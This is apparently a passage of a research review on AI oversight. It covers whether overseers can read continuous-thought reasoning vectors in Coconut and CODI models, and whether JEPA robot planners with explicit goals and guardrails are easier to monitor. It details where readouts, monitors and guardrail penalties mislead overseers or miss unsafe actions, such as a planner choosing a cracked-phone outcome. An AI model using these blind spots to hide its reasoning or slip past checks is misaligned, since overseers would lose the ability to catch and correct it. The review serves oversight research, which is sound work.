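Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for whole solutions in four models. These were Coconut and CODI versions of both GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and all four used six continuous thoughts. They tested the models on 1,194 school arithmetic problems from GSM8k-Aug, a dataset with written solutions.

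Their program worked backwards from the answer. It looked for each intermediate result among the top ten readings, then looked at earlier positions for the numbers that produced it. It ignored plus and minus signs, which the models rarely encode. A solution counted only if the program found every step. For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the success rate depended on how strict the search was:

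| What the program accepted | Solutions found |
|---|---|
| Only the dataset's own solution | 54% |
| Any known valid solution | 65% |
| Any known valid solution, with the question's own numbers taken as given | 93% |

The most generous rule is reasonable because the model can look back at the question and doesn't need to copy its numbers into the vectors. Under that rule, the other three models scored 65% to 71%. They scored only 8% to 17% when the question's numbers also had to appear in the vectors.

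With ten readings at every position, a search might find almost any solution by chance. To check this, the researchers also searched for five solutions of the same length from other problems. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time.

When the models answered wrongly, the program still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with $60. Coconut answered 140, apparently adding the $40 instead of subtracting it. 140 ranked first in the readings, but 60 also appeared, so an overseer who searched only for the right solution would have found 60 and misunderstood what the model did.

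Longer solutions were harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85% to 20%. Some of these failures come from the search. In one problem, for instance, the model combined two steps by adding three numbers at once, but none of the solutions on file did this. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound. The decline is still discouraging for an overseer, who would most want to read long reasoning.

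### Finding a solution without knowing it in advance

An overseer usually has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that proposes calculations and tests them by changing the question.

In a problem about medals, one vector is read as 17, and the question contains the numbers 22, 5 and 10. Both 22 − 5 and 22 + 5 − 10 equal 17. Changing the 5 to a 6 would distinguish them, because the first would then give 16 and the second 18. The program makes three such changes for each candidate calculation and checks whether the vector's reading changes to the calculation's new result. 22 − 5 passed all three tests, and 22 + 5 − 10 passed one.

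They ran the method on 460 problems in which the numbers were all different and each fit into one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test, 84% with two tests, and 67% with all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so an overseer could treat a missing solution as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

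Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model hardly affected CODI's results but lowered Coconut's by up to 49 points. The method also does not alter the vectors. It shows that a reading follows a particular calculation, but the model could still reach its answer in another way, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim to rule this out.

### Does the answer need the vectors?

Stopping a model early can test whether it needs its continuous thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe made models answer after zero to five of their six vectors, and measured how much of the reasoning the models needed before their answers stopped changing. They used arithmetic problems and two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA, which ask whether something belongs to a category, given statements such as "every yerpus is a yimpus". For comparison, they cut written chains of thought short in the same way.

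| Model | Arithmetic | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, GPT-2 | 99.3% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 53.6% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| Written reasoning, Llama | 90.6% | 74.7% | 54.7% |
| Coconut, Llama | 22.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CODI, Llama | 37.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any vectors. This casts some doubt on Hao and colleagues' well-known suggestion that Coconut's vectors search several branches of a puzzle at once. In their tests on GPT-2, Coconut scored 98.0% on ProsQA, compared with 74.2% for written reasoning.

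Dilgren and Wiegreffe traced the advantage to training. They trained models that could answer immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. On both sets of puzzles, the Coconut models scored the same with continuous thoughts as without them. Even on arithmetic, only CODI on GPT-2 gained much from continuous thoughts, scoring 33.7% with them and 27.8% when answering immediately. Writing out the steps raised arithmetic scores by 9 to 30 points.

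Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed the continuous-thought vectors from separately trained GPT-2 models. Coconut's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI's fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. On ProsQA, Coconut's accuracy fell by 0.2 points and CODI's did not fall.

Removing vectors from a model trained with them could lower its accuracy regardless of what the vectors contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tried replacing each vector with its average over many problems, which erases whatever is specific to the question. Accuracy fell by 5.8 to 31.5 points on arithmetic and changed by at most 0.2 points on the logic puzzles, so the arithmetic vectors evidently contain information about the particular problem.

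*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, December 2025) reached a more negative conclusion about larger models. The study tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, and replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning it had produced for a different question. Swapping written reasoning cut accuracy by 19 to 50 points. Swapping Coconut's vectors changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +0.9 points, though 8% to 23% of individual answers changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders that don't encode reasoning.

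That conclusion is too broad. The models were trained on PrOntoQA, where the vectors turn out to be unnecessary, and MMLU questions often require recalling a fact more than calculating. The experiment shows that a Coconut model can learn to produce vectors it hardly uses, but it is weak evidence about models that have learned to use them for arithmetic.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut training encourages shortcuts. They trained a model this way on questions accompanied by passages that hinted at the right answer without stating it. The model scored nearly 100% when the hint was right, 13% when there was no hint, and almost zero when the hint pointed to a wrong answer. The share of answers that followed a misleading hint rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only written reasoning, to nearly 100% after the second, which introduced vectors. But by then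 the model had also trained on the hints for twice as long, so the vectors may not have caused the increase.

### How one vector affects the others

To find which vectors matter, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one vector at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters, then recomputed everything after it. This changed 10% to 20% of arithmetic answers or more in several models, but mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. A vector in the middle often mattered most, and stronger models were less sensitive. Replacing the vector with an average or adding noise to it gave a similar pattern across the steps.

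To measure how the effect spreads, they then zeroed vector t, made the model answer right after a later vector s, and recorded how far the probabilities for the correct answer shifted. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next one. In the continuous-thought models, the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went from an early vector straight to the last. An overseer who read the vectors in order could therefore misjudge which results depended on which.

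In a third experiment, Li and colleagues tested when a model settles on an answer. For yes-or-no questions, they took the smaller of the two answers' probabilities at each vector. A value near 0.5 means both answers are still open, and a value near 0 means the model strongly favors one. When they read these probabilities in the model's usual answer format, one answer dominated from early on. With a separate probe, they found considerable support for both answers until the last vector. An overseer using only one of these readouts would be misled about how early the answer was fixed.

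### The same patterns without continuous thoughts

The readings could also come from something other than continuous thought. To test this, Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same sequence of stages as Coconut, but replaced Coconut's vectors with fixed, learned tokens. These tokens give the control more positions at which to compute, but don't feed its output back in.

On ProsQA, the control's probability gradually concentrated on the branch leading to the right answer, a pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search through several branches. A Coconut model that kept the loop but was trained with the stages mixed up showed the opposite. The pattern therefore seems to depend on the order of training and can arise without continuous thoughts.

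The arithmetic result is more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on the logit lens, because the model with more readable intermediate results depended less on the tokens that held them. The lens found correct intermediate results more often in the control than in CODI, but removing the control's extra tokens lowered its accuracy by only 5.0 points, compared with 16.2 points for removing CODI's vectors.

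The readings are not simply an artefact of the lens, because an ordinary GPT-2 without training on the task produced almost none. The control had also learned from written solutions, and a transformer can work out a partial result at a spare position without a loop, so the control may really have calculated the 30 and the 40. The experiment shows that a readable 30 is not proof that continuous thought produced the answer.

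Aswal and colleagues went on to copy internal states between runs. They ran the model on one question, then on a question with a different answer, and inserted states from the first run into the second. Let D be the distance between the second run's output probabilities and the first's. The effect of the insertion is

effect = 1 − D(with insertion) / D(without)

If D falls from 2.0 to 0.5, the effect is 0.75; fully recovering the first answer would give 1. On ProsQA, inserting the thoughts recovered nothing, while inserting the states for the question recovered a great deal. On arithmetic, inserting single thoughts had small effects, but inserting all of them together gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI. The information is apparently spread over several vectors, so reading one correctly may reveal only part of it.

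They also identified the few directions in each vector to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Deleting these directions hurt performance on arithmetic, while deleting the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive directions made no difference, but amplifying them strongly could change Coconut's answer. A direction can therefore affect the answer when amplified even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. Aswal and colleagues conclude that people should treat continuous thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

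### Steering the answer through the vectors

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They studied Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and call the vectors "steerable, semantic reasoning blueprints". A linear map could largely convert the vectors into the hidden states of the corresponding written steps. The logit lens's top reading matched the written step 38% of the time.

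They also edited the vectors and counted how many answers changed:

| Change | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards one that supports an answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Insert the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Insert the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

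The targeted edits changed about twice as many answers as removing the vectors. An experimenter can therefore steer the model through the vectors, but they normally contribute less than this result suggests. The reported results include no random edit of the same size, which matters because Aswal and colleagues found that amplifying random directions changed arithmetic answers about as often as amplifying the sensitive ones.

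Keeping the first vector prevented only 2 of the 10.7 percentage points of changes, although Chang and colleagues describe early vectors as critical. When they inserted another problem's vectors, the probabilities moved towards that problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, but only 2.5% of answers changed. They interpret the shift in probabilities as a transferred plan, but because so few answers changed, the result looks much more like that of the swap by Zhang and colleagues.

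Edits that Chang and colleagues based on these findings raised accuracy in every setting they tried, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2% on arithmetic, came from nudging a vector towards the correct answer. As they describe it, this edit uses information about the correct answer, so some gain is unsurprising. The other edits rely less on that information, so their small but consistent gains are better evidence that the vectors hold usable structure.

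### The path from one vector to the next

An overseer could also look for warning signs in how the vectors move, without translating them. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treated the six vectors as points on a path. If one step along the path has length d₁ and the next has length d₂, they compute

λ = ln(d₂ / d₁)

A step of length 4 followed by one of length 2 gives about −0.69, which means the path is contracting. The reverse gives +0.69. This measure was applied to GPT-2 models and 8,792 arithmetic problems.

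CODI's paths contracted, while Coconut's expanded sharply around the third step. Duraipandian and colleagues suggest that CODI closes in on one solution and Coconut explores several. Extra training that ties each vector to its written reasoning step removed Coconut's expansion and made CODI's paths contract more. But a larger movement between vectors doesn't show that a model is exploring several solutions, and the researchers didn't edit the vectors to test whether the movement affects the answer.

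The paths were a poor guide to correctness. When the researchers projected them onto a plane, the average paths for right and wrong answers nearly coincided, and the main directions separated early vectors from late ones. The paper's discussion links CODI's correct answers to shorter paths, but its measurements show slightly longer ones. Sensitivity to noise looks more promising, because in the models with extra training, small disturbances to the input moved the vectors more when the answer was wrong.

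The strong difference between early and late vectors also weakens one of Chang and colleagues' results. They trained a small network to assign each vector a score that falls from one step to the next, and the scores fell steadily in 99% of cases. They take this as evidence of an orderly descent towards the answer, but the network could have produced these scores just by recognising each vector's position in the sequence.

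### Why the studies disagree

The task explains most of the disagreement over whether models use their vectors. The same kinds of change have large effects on arithmetic and almost none on logic puzzles or general knowledge:

| Study | Model | Task | Change to the vectors | Effect on accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aswal and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | arithmetic | removed | −28.0 |
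| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut, GPT-2 | arithmetic | averaged | −26.0 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Coconut, Llama 1B | arithmetic | averaged | −5.8 |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | CODI, Llama 1B | arithmetic | averaged | −25.0 |
| Aswal and colleagues | Coconut, GPT-2 | ProsQA | removed | −0.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coconut, 7B to 8B | MMLU | swapped | −3.4 to +0.9 |

The base model matters too. Coconut on Llama scored 35.7% on arithmetic, while a Llama model trained to answer immediately scored 30.1%, so Coconut's vectors added little. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because CODI lost 25 points on the same Llama model.

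These drops also depend on whether training gave the model another way to answer. Coconut on GPT-2 does badly without its vectors partly because it wasn't trained to answer without them. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained it to answer both with and without them, the vectors made no difference. Aswal and colleagues trained a Coconut model on mixed stages, and its arithmetic score rose from 30.8% to 39.1% when they removed its vectors. A large drop shows that a particular model relies on its vectors, but the task may not require them.

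The results also depend on the choice of measure. For CODI on GPT-2, averaging the vectors lowered accuracy by 31.5 points in one study, while removing them lowered it by 16.2 points in the other. The two models were trained separately, which could explain part of the gap, but a misleading vector may well do more harm than a missing one. Counting changed answers gives different figures again, because some wrong answers become right.

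The remaining disagreement is about what can be concluded from a readable vector. Chang and colleagues have good evidence that the vectors resemble written steps, while Aswal and colleagues show, also with good evidence, that this resemblance can appear where the model hardly depends on it. Both findings can be right, but the second matters more for an overseer, because a plausible solution found there could be falsely reassuring.

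### Small models that learned from written solutions

All these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed ones used GPT-2 Small. The models had only five or six continuous thoughts. Most of the evidence that people can read these thoughts comes from school arithmetic, where each intermediate result is a number that often fits into a single token, whereas a plan to deceive somebody does not.

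The models also learned from written solutions, so their vectors may naturally stay close to the words they replaced. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be due to this training, and that the logit lens may fail on a model that learns to reason in vectors during pretraining.

Early evidence suggests that training history matters. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite work in which small Coconut models trained from random weights searched several branches of ProsQA in parallel, while models adapted from an existing language model did not. They also cite a study of Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model, which learned to use its loops during pretraining. In that model, the logit lens's readings became less meaningful as the number of loops grew.

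## Do an explicit goal and an explicit search make a JEPA planner easier to oversee?

Unlike a continuous-thought model, a JEPA planner keeps its goal separate from its predictions and chooses actions by an explicit search. Yann LeCun argues that such systems are safer than language models. An overseer can see much of the search, but the energy used to choose actions is a distance between latents, and some recent models can act without searching.

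### LeCun's claim

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called for AI systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, for example to refuse harmful requests. This makes harmful output less likely but can't rule it out. LeCun instead proposes a system that can act only by searching for actions that satisfy its objective and guardrails.

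LeCun repeated the argument in February 2026 in a dispute with Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had proposed that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He considers language models unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He writes that AI systems should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them", and must obey their guardrails by construction.

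A planner with guardrails could minimise

energy = ‖ẑ − z_g‖ + w₁·g₁(ẑ) + w₂·g₂(ẑ) + …

Here ẑ is the predicted latent and z_g the latent of the goal. Each g is high when the predicted state breaks one rule, and each w sets that rule's weight. A planner that minimises this sum will still break a rule if doing so raises the weighted penalty by 0.01 and reduces the distance to the goal by 0.02. To guarantee that no rule is broken, the planner would have to recognise and discard every candidate that breaks one. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA have no guardrail terms, so their results don't test this part of LeCun's claim.

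Critics of the 2022 proposal pointed to what it leaves open. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that LeCun specifies neither the guardrail terms nor how the configurator, the module that sets up the others for a task, would learn to adjust them. The configurator matters for safety because people can change what the agent pursues only through it. LeCun suggests keeping its adjustments simple, perhaps limiting them to the relative weights of a few built-in drives, to make the agent easier to predict. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* says the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem in the intrinsic cost, the part that designers fix in advance.

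LeCun treats such gaps as ordinary engineering work. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, quotes a similar view from his talk in Seoul in October 2026. He said that recent security incidents with AI agents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risks.

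### What an overseer can see

Without any interpretability tools, the overseer of a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC can see:

- the goal image
- every candidate action, in physical units
- the energy of each candidate
- the action the robot carries out

An online viewer from French Tech Journal displays this information for LeWorldModel as it plans how to push the T-shaped block. The viewer steps through 80 frames and draws each candidate as a line, teal for low energy and red for high. It highlights the candidates that the search kept. Someone watching can see whether the candidates included a detour and whether the best ones are similar, but not why a candidate has high energy.

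An overseer can also use the energies to spot a poor plan. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* tested a planner on 1,400 simulated tasks in which a robot arm rearranges blocks. The energy of the first plan predicted the robot's success better than the number of skills the task required. A high energy meant that the search had found no sequence predicted to reach the goal, so an overseer could have stopped the robot before it moved. But this result comes from the version of the planner that used hand-written action labels. Versions that learned their own codes for actions sometimes found plans with low energies and then failed to carry them out.

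### Two outcomes with nearly the same energy

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table that has a phone on it. As in V-JEPA 2, the latent has 256 cells, and the energy is the average difference from the goal over all of them. Movement A puts the cup down safely. Movement B puts it a few millimetres closer to its position in the goal image, but cracks the phone's screen.

| | A: phone intact | B: phone cracked |
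|---|---|---|
| Cells that differ from the goal by 0.40 | 256 | 251 |
| Cells around the cup that differ by 0.30 | 0 | 4 |
| Cell with the crack, which differs by 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy | 0.4000 | 0.3992 |

The two latents are almost identical. The crack adds about 0.0008 to B's energy, and the cup's better position removes about 0.0016, so the planner chooses B. If the encoder had discarded the crack, B's energy would be even lower.

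An overseer could split the energy by cell and find a cell that stands out. But a distance of 0.60 doesn't show whether the cause is a crack, a shadow or a reflection. Large differences can also be harmless. A decorative border changed Resani and Shi's latents more than a step of movement did.

The goal image shows an intact phone, so the energy does penalise the crack, and a designer could make the planner choose A by multiplying the difference in the phone's cell by ten. But the designer would have to know in advance that the phone matters and where it will be, and the same weight would also increase the penalty for a harmless reflection on the screen.

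Ordinary JEPA training does not give latent distance any particular meaning. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* points out that training rewards accurate predictions over a short horizon, while a planner has to rank futures by their progress towards a goal. Planners use latent distance for this ranking, even though it is a by-product of training.

Sometimes even different actions produce nearly the same latent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, argue that a planner then has little evidence for choosing between them and may select the wrong one. Their remedy adds a small network, D, that has to recover the action from the change in the latent:

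L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · ‖D(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ) − aₜ‖²

The network receives only the change, so the change has to contain information about the action. This raised planning success from LeWorldModel's 64.1% to 79.3% on a task with a robot arm and a cube, and from 74.9% to 100% on navigation between two rooms. The gains on two other tasks were under five percentage points.

An overseer could also use such a network to check forecasts. If the proposed action is a move left but D decodes a move right from the predicted change, the forecast is suspect. Zhang and colleagues used D only during training and did not test this.

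### Guardrails need a classifier

A hand-written program can enforce some guardrails, because a robot's actions have physical units. It can reject movements that are too fast or that would take the gripper outside a marked area. But to detect a cracked phone from a latent, a developer has to train a classifier on latents from scenes with and without damage, and the classifier will make mistakes.

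*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* measured such mistakes with classifiers that read the world model's latents, although they predicted whether the robot could carry out an action, not whether the action was safe. Their AUCs were 0.73 and 0.78 for two kinds of learned action. An AUC of 0.73 means that the classifier scores an action that works above one that doesn't 73% of the time. A classifier for a simple danger might do much better, but it would need examples of the danger, which developers may be reluctant to stage.

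The search can amplify even a good classifier's errors. Suppose 400 of 8,000 candidates would cause damage and the classifier misses 1% of them, so four get through. If damage tends to come from shortcuts, these four may have some of the lowest energies. The cross-entropy method would then keep them and sample the next round around them, producing more candidates of the kind the classifier misses.

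LeCun's comparison with aircraft suggests the reply that engineers don't rely on one safeguard. A robot can also have force limits, an emergency stop and a fence. The ethics statement of *LeWAM*, whose JEPA has controlled real robots, says that physical deployment "requires independent safety mechanisms". These make a robot safer whatever model controls it, so they are not a particular advantage of objective-driven design.

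### How a search finds the predictor's mistakes

The planner can choose a candidate because a predictor error makes that candidate's energy too low. The more candidates the planner tests, the larger the most favourable error is likely to be.

To see the size of the effect, suppose all the candidates are equally good and the predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.01. The winner is then simply the candidate with the most favourable error:

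| Candidates tested | Average error in the winner's energy |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.015 |
| 1,000 | −0.032 |
| 10,000 | −0.039 |

On the reaching task that Assran and colleagues mapped, the energies of all the movements lay between about 0.40 and 0.44, so errors of this size could determine which movement is chosen. Similar candidates share real errors, so there are fewer independent errors than candidates. But real errors can be far larger for actions unlike any in the training data, and nothing in the energy itself stops a search from considering those actions.

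In experiments by Hegde and colleagues, searches over raw actions nearly always failed, while the model's own policy usually succeeded. One remedy is to keep the search close to actions like those the model was trained on. *LeWAM* starts from plans from a learned policy and adds a small penalty for moving far from them.

Another remedy is to estimate how reliable each prediction is. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he believes future AI systems should have this ability. He presents it as a basis for curiosity. On this view, a system that is unsure what an action will do should try it and learn from the result. A robot working near people would instead need to use the same estimate to avoid such actions.

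A developer could get a rough estimate of a forecast's uncertainty by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose three predictors give movement A energies of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.42, and movement B energies of 0.34, 0.42 and 0.50. A planner with only the first predictor would choose B because its energy is lower. If the planner instead adds the gap between the highest and lowest energies to the average, A scores 0.41 + 0.02 = 0.43 and B scores 0.42 + 0.16 = 0.58, so it chooses A. The overseer can also monitor this gap, but it won't reveal mistakes that the predictors share. For example, three predictors trained on recordings without phones could all wrongly predict that the phone survives.

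Frequent replanning also helps, because the planner starts each time from a real frame and can correct a bad movement with the next one. But it can't undo lasting damage, such as a broken phone.

### Super Mario

A planner can fail even when its predictions are good. *LeMario* (Bai, 2026) trains a model with LeWorldModel's design on the video game Super Mario Bros., using 737,134 frames from 280 episodes across 32 levels. The model predicts the next latent from earlier latents and the buttons pressed in between.

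Consecutive frames in a video game look similar, so a model can get a low error by predicting no change. Bai therefore compared the model's predictions with a no-change prediction, and with the model's own predictions when the button inputs were shuffled. On unfamiliar episodes, the model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines, and it used the button inputs. With a screenshot of a nearby place as the goal, the planner brought Mario to within two and five pixels of the targets.

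When Bai then moved the goal further into the level, Mario could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle or reach a single distant goal. Bai says the model had learned to predict the game but not how to make progress through it.

One likely reason is that the goal is a whole screenshot, so the distance to it depends on the scenery, the enemies and the clock as well as Mario's position. Halfway through a level, going the right way may not make the screen look more like the goal. An overseer would see a sensible goal, accurate forecasts and a list of energies even though Mario was stuck in front of a pipe.

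*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* measured a similar failure in a simulation of two rooms with a distant door. The best planner that relied on a single latent score reached 26.5% of its goals. Planners that received nearby waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%, so the latents themselves were usable. The study also found a simpler fault in some planners, which score the state after a long sequence of actions but carry out only the first few. The robot may never reach the state that was scored. Scoring earlier states as well fixed the results on two standard tasks.

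These failures make a planner less useful, but a robot that gets stuck is often harmless. They matter for oversight because LeCun assumes that the stated objective determines what the system does. If the energy is a poor measure of progress, a person who knows the goal still can't predict what the planner will do.

### Goals in words

A goal image is awkward to make and contains many irrelevant details. An instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon" is easier to give and easier for an overseer to read. LAGO, a planner by Barbeau and colleagues, accepts such instructions and turns them into a series of latent sub-goals that no person supplied.

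LAGO uses one predictor for two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent. Given an instruction and a number ρ between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent of the scene when that fraction of the task is complete. To plan, LAGO predicts five sub-goals, g₁ to g₅, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and searches for actions that minimise approximately

J = Σ λᵏ · min over h of ‖ẑ_h − g_k‖²

For each sub-goal, only the closest moment h in the rollout counts, so the rollout can take a curved path as long as it passes near the sub-goals. λ gives earlier sub-goals more weight. LAGO predicts all five sub-goals again after every step.

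In a grid world with water hazards and goals ten steps away, LAGO succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 30% for a policy trained to imitate the same demonstrations. It failed with only one sub-goal. It also did worse than the imitating policy on the two hardest settings of a cube task (29% against 45%, and 11% against 40%), probably because the predictor handles grasping poorly.

Perfect predictions did not make up for unreliable scores in another of Barbeau and colleagues' tests. The planners used the real simulator to predict results, so every prediction was correct, and a vision-language model scored how well each result matched the instruction. With one such model, the planner succeeded in 6% of grid-world trials and in none in a scene with a drawer and a window. With the best model, which had received extra training on the same demonstrations, the planner was still 44.4 points behind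 LAGO in the grid world and 6.6 points behind in the other scene.

LAGO gives an overseer a readable instruction but less certainty about the planner's target. With a goal image, the encoder computes the goal's latent directly from a picture the overseer can inspect. With LAGO, the target is the model's interpretation of a sentence. A low energy shows only that the rollout comes close to that interpretation, which can be inaccurate. In the grid world, LAGO did about as well as a version given correct sub-goals when the goal was two or six steps away, but worse when it was ten or more steps away. An overseer should therefore log the sub-goals as well as the sentence, and look up the nearest real frame for each sub-goal.

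### LeWAM and acting without a search

*LeWAM*, from October 2026, describes a 17-million-parameter model that can either plan or act without planning. (Hegde and colleagues gave the same name to a different model that month.) One part of the model predicts the next latent from past latents and actions. Another part, the policy, turns random noise step by step into a short series of actions. The two parts share an encoder and train together. Only the policy receives the goal, so the predictions don't depend on it.

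When LeWAM plans, it proceeds as follows:

1. The policy proposes a group of candidate plans, using the predictor to work out the state from which each later part of a plan starts.
2. The planner calculates how small changes to each plan would reduce the distance to the goal's latent, and adjusts the plans accordingly.
3. It picks the plan with the lowest energy, and the robot carries out the first few actions.

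The search begins with sensible plans, so it needs far fewer candidates. LeWAM produced 52.5 plans a second, compared with 1.62 for LeWorldModel with the cross-entropy method. When the goal was 100 steps away, LeWAM succeeded in 46.2% of trials on four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. An overseer still gets a goal, candidates and energies, but a learned policy limits which plans the search considers, so the log won't include options that the policy never proposes.

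LeWAM can also skip steps 2 and 3 and carry out whatever the policy proposes. In four simulated tasks with a goal image, this succeeded 86.7% of the time on average. Planning with the search raised the success rate by 14.7 points on the task with the T-shaped block.

The tests on real robots used only the policy. For these tests, the model was trained without any goal input and learned each task from demonstrations. It completed 30 of 90 trials, against 35 for a standard policy of another kind and 26 for the much larger π0.5. An overseer of these trials had no goal image, rejected candidates or energies to inspect. LeCun's argument gives no assurance here, because the robot isn't minimising a stated objective when it acts. It is imitating its demonstrators, and LeCun criticises language models for the same kind of imitation.

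Other groups have also used JEPA training to produce policies. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) trains the network that generates actions to predict changes in V-JEPA's latents as well. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports a more compact policy that succeeds in 95.2% of trials on 20 simulated tasks in standard scenes and 56.5% in randomised ones, 15.3 and 19.6 percentage points higher than JEPA-WAM. If policies like these become good enough, developers will have little practical reason to run a slow search.

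A model like LeWAM would still allow a check on the robot's actions with modest extra computation. Before the robot moves, the predictor can forecast the result of the action the policy proposes, and a monitor can compare that forecast with a goal or test it against guardrails. However, the policy doesn't use the forecast to choose the action.

### Plans made of symbols

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* shows that an overseer benefits when the steps of a plan have names. A simulated Franka arm had to rearrange six coloured blocks, which took up to 14 skills, such as placing a block in an area or stacking it on another. A policy turned each skill into 256 small movements, and a JEPA predicted the latent of the scene after the whole skill.

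In the symbolic version, each action has a label such as "stack red on blue". Hand-written rules specify the action's preconditions, such as nothing resting on the red block, and its effects, such as red now resting on blue. An overseer can read both the plan and the state expected after every step without a probe or decoder. A guardrail such as "never put anything on the green block" would take one line of code.

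The researchers compared these labels with three kinds of action that a planner can use without labelled demonstrations:

| Action | Tasks needing one skill | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic label | 93% to 96% | 93% to 96% up to six skills |
| Object-centric code | 92% | half to three quarters of the label's success for two to five skills |
| General learned code | 79% | 5% at six skills |
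| Compressed noise that steers the policy | 8% | 0% |

A planner that searched over small movements instead of skills solved 1% of the one-skill tasks. All the methods got worse beyond six skills.

LeCun, by contrast, says in the interview with Manyika that search should take place in "an abstract continuous representation space", not in language, because that is how people think. The experiment doesn't refute him, since the symbolic planner also relied on latents. The symbols determined which plans were possible, and the JEPA ranked those plans by their distance from the goal's latent. When the researchers removed the world model and chose valid labels at random, the robot solved none of the tasks.

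The labels' advantage also came mostly from the hand-written rules. Without them, the success rate of planning with labels fell by 10 to 47 points on the shorter tasks, close to that of the object-centric code, so readable names alone didn't improve planning much. Somebody had to work out the rules of the block world and label every demonstration, which would be far harder for a kitchen.

The object-centric code might be a practical compromise. It has separate entries for the block that moves, the place or block it moves to, and its rough position there. The model learned the code without action labels, but an overseer could read most of it as a statement such as "block 3 goes onto block 5". The arm did what the code specified in 92% of tests, and what the symbolic labels specified in 98%.

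Symbols can also be wrong or incomplete. When the system had to estimate the blocks' positions from camera images, it got the symbolic state right in 90% of scenes. The state also records only which object rests where, so a planner using it would have no record of the cracked phone unless somebody had included a symbol for damage.
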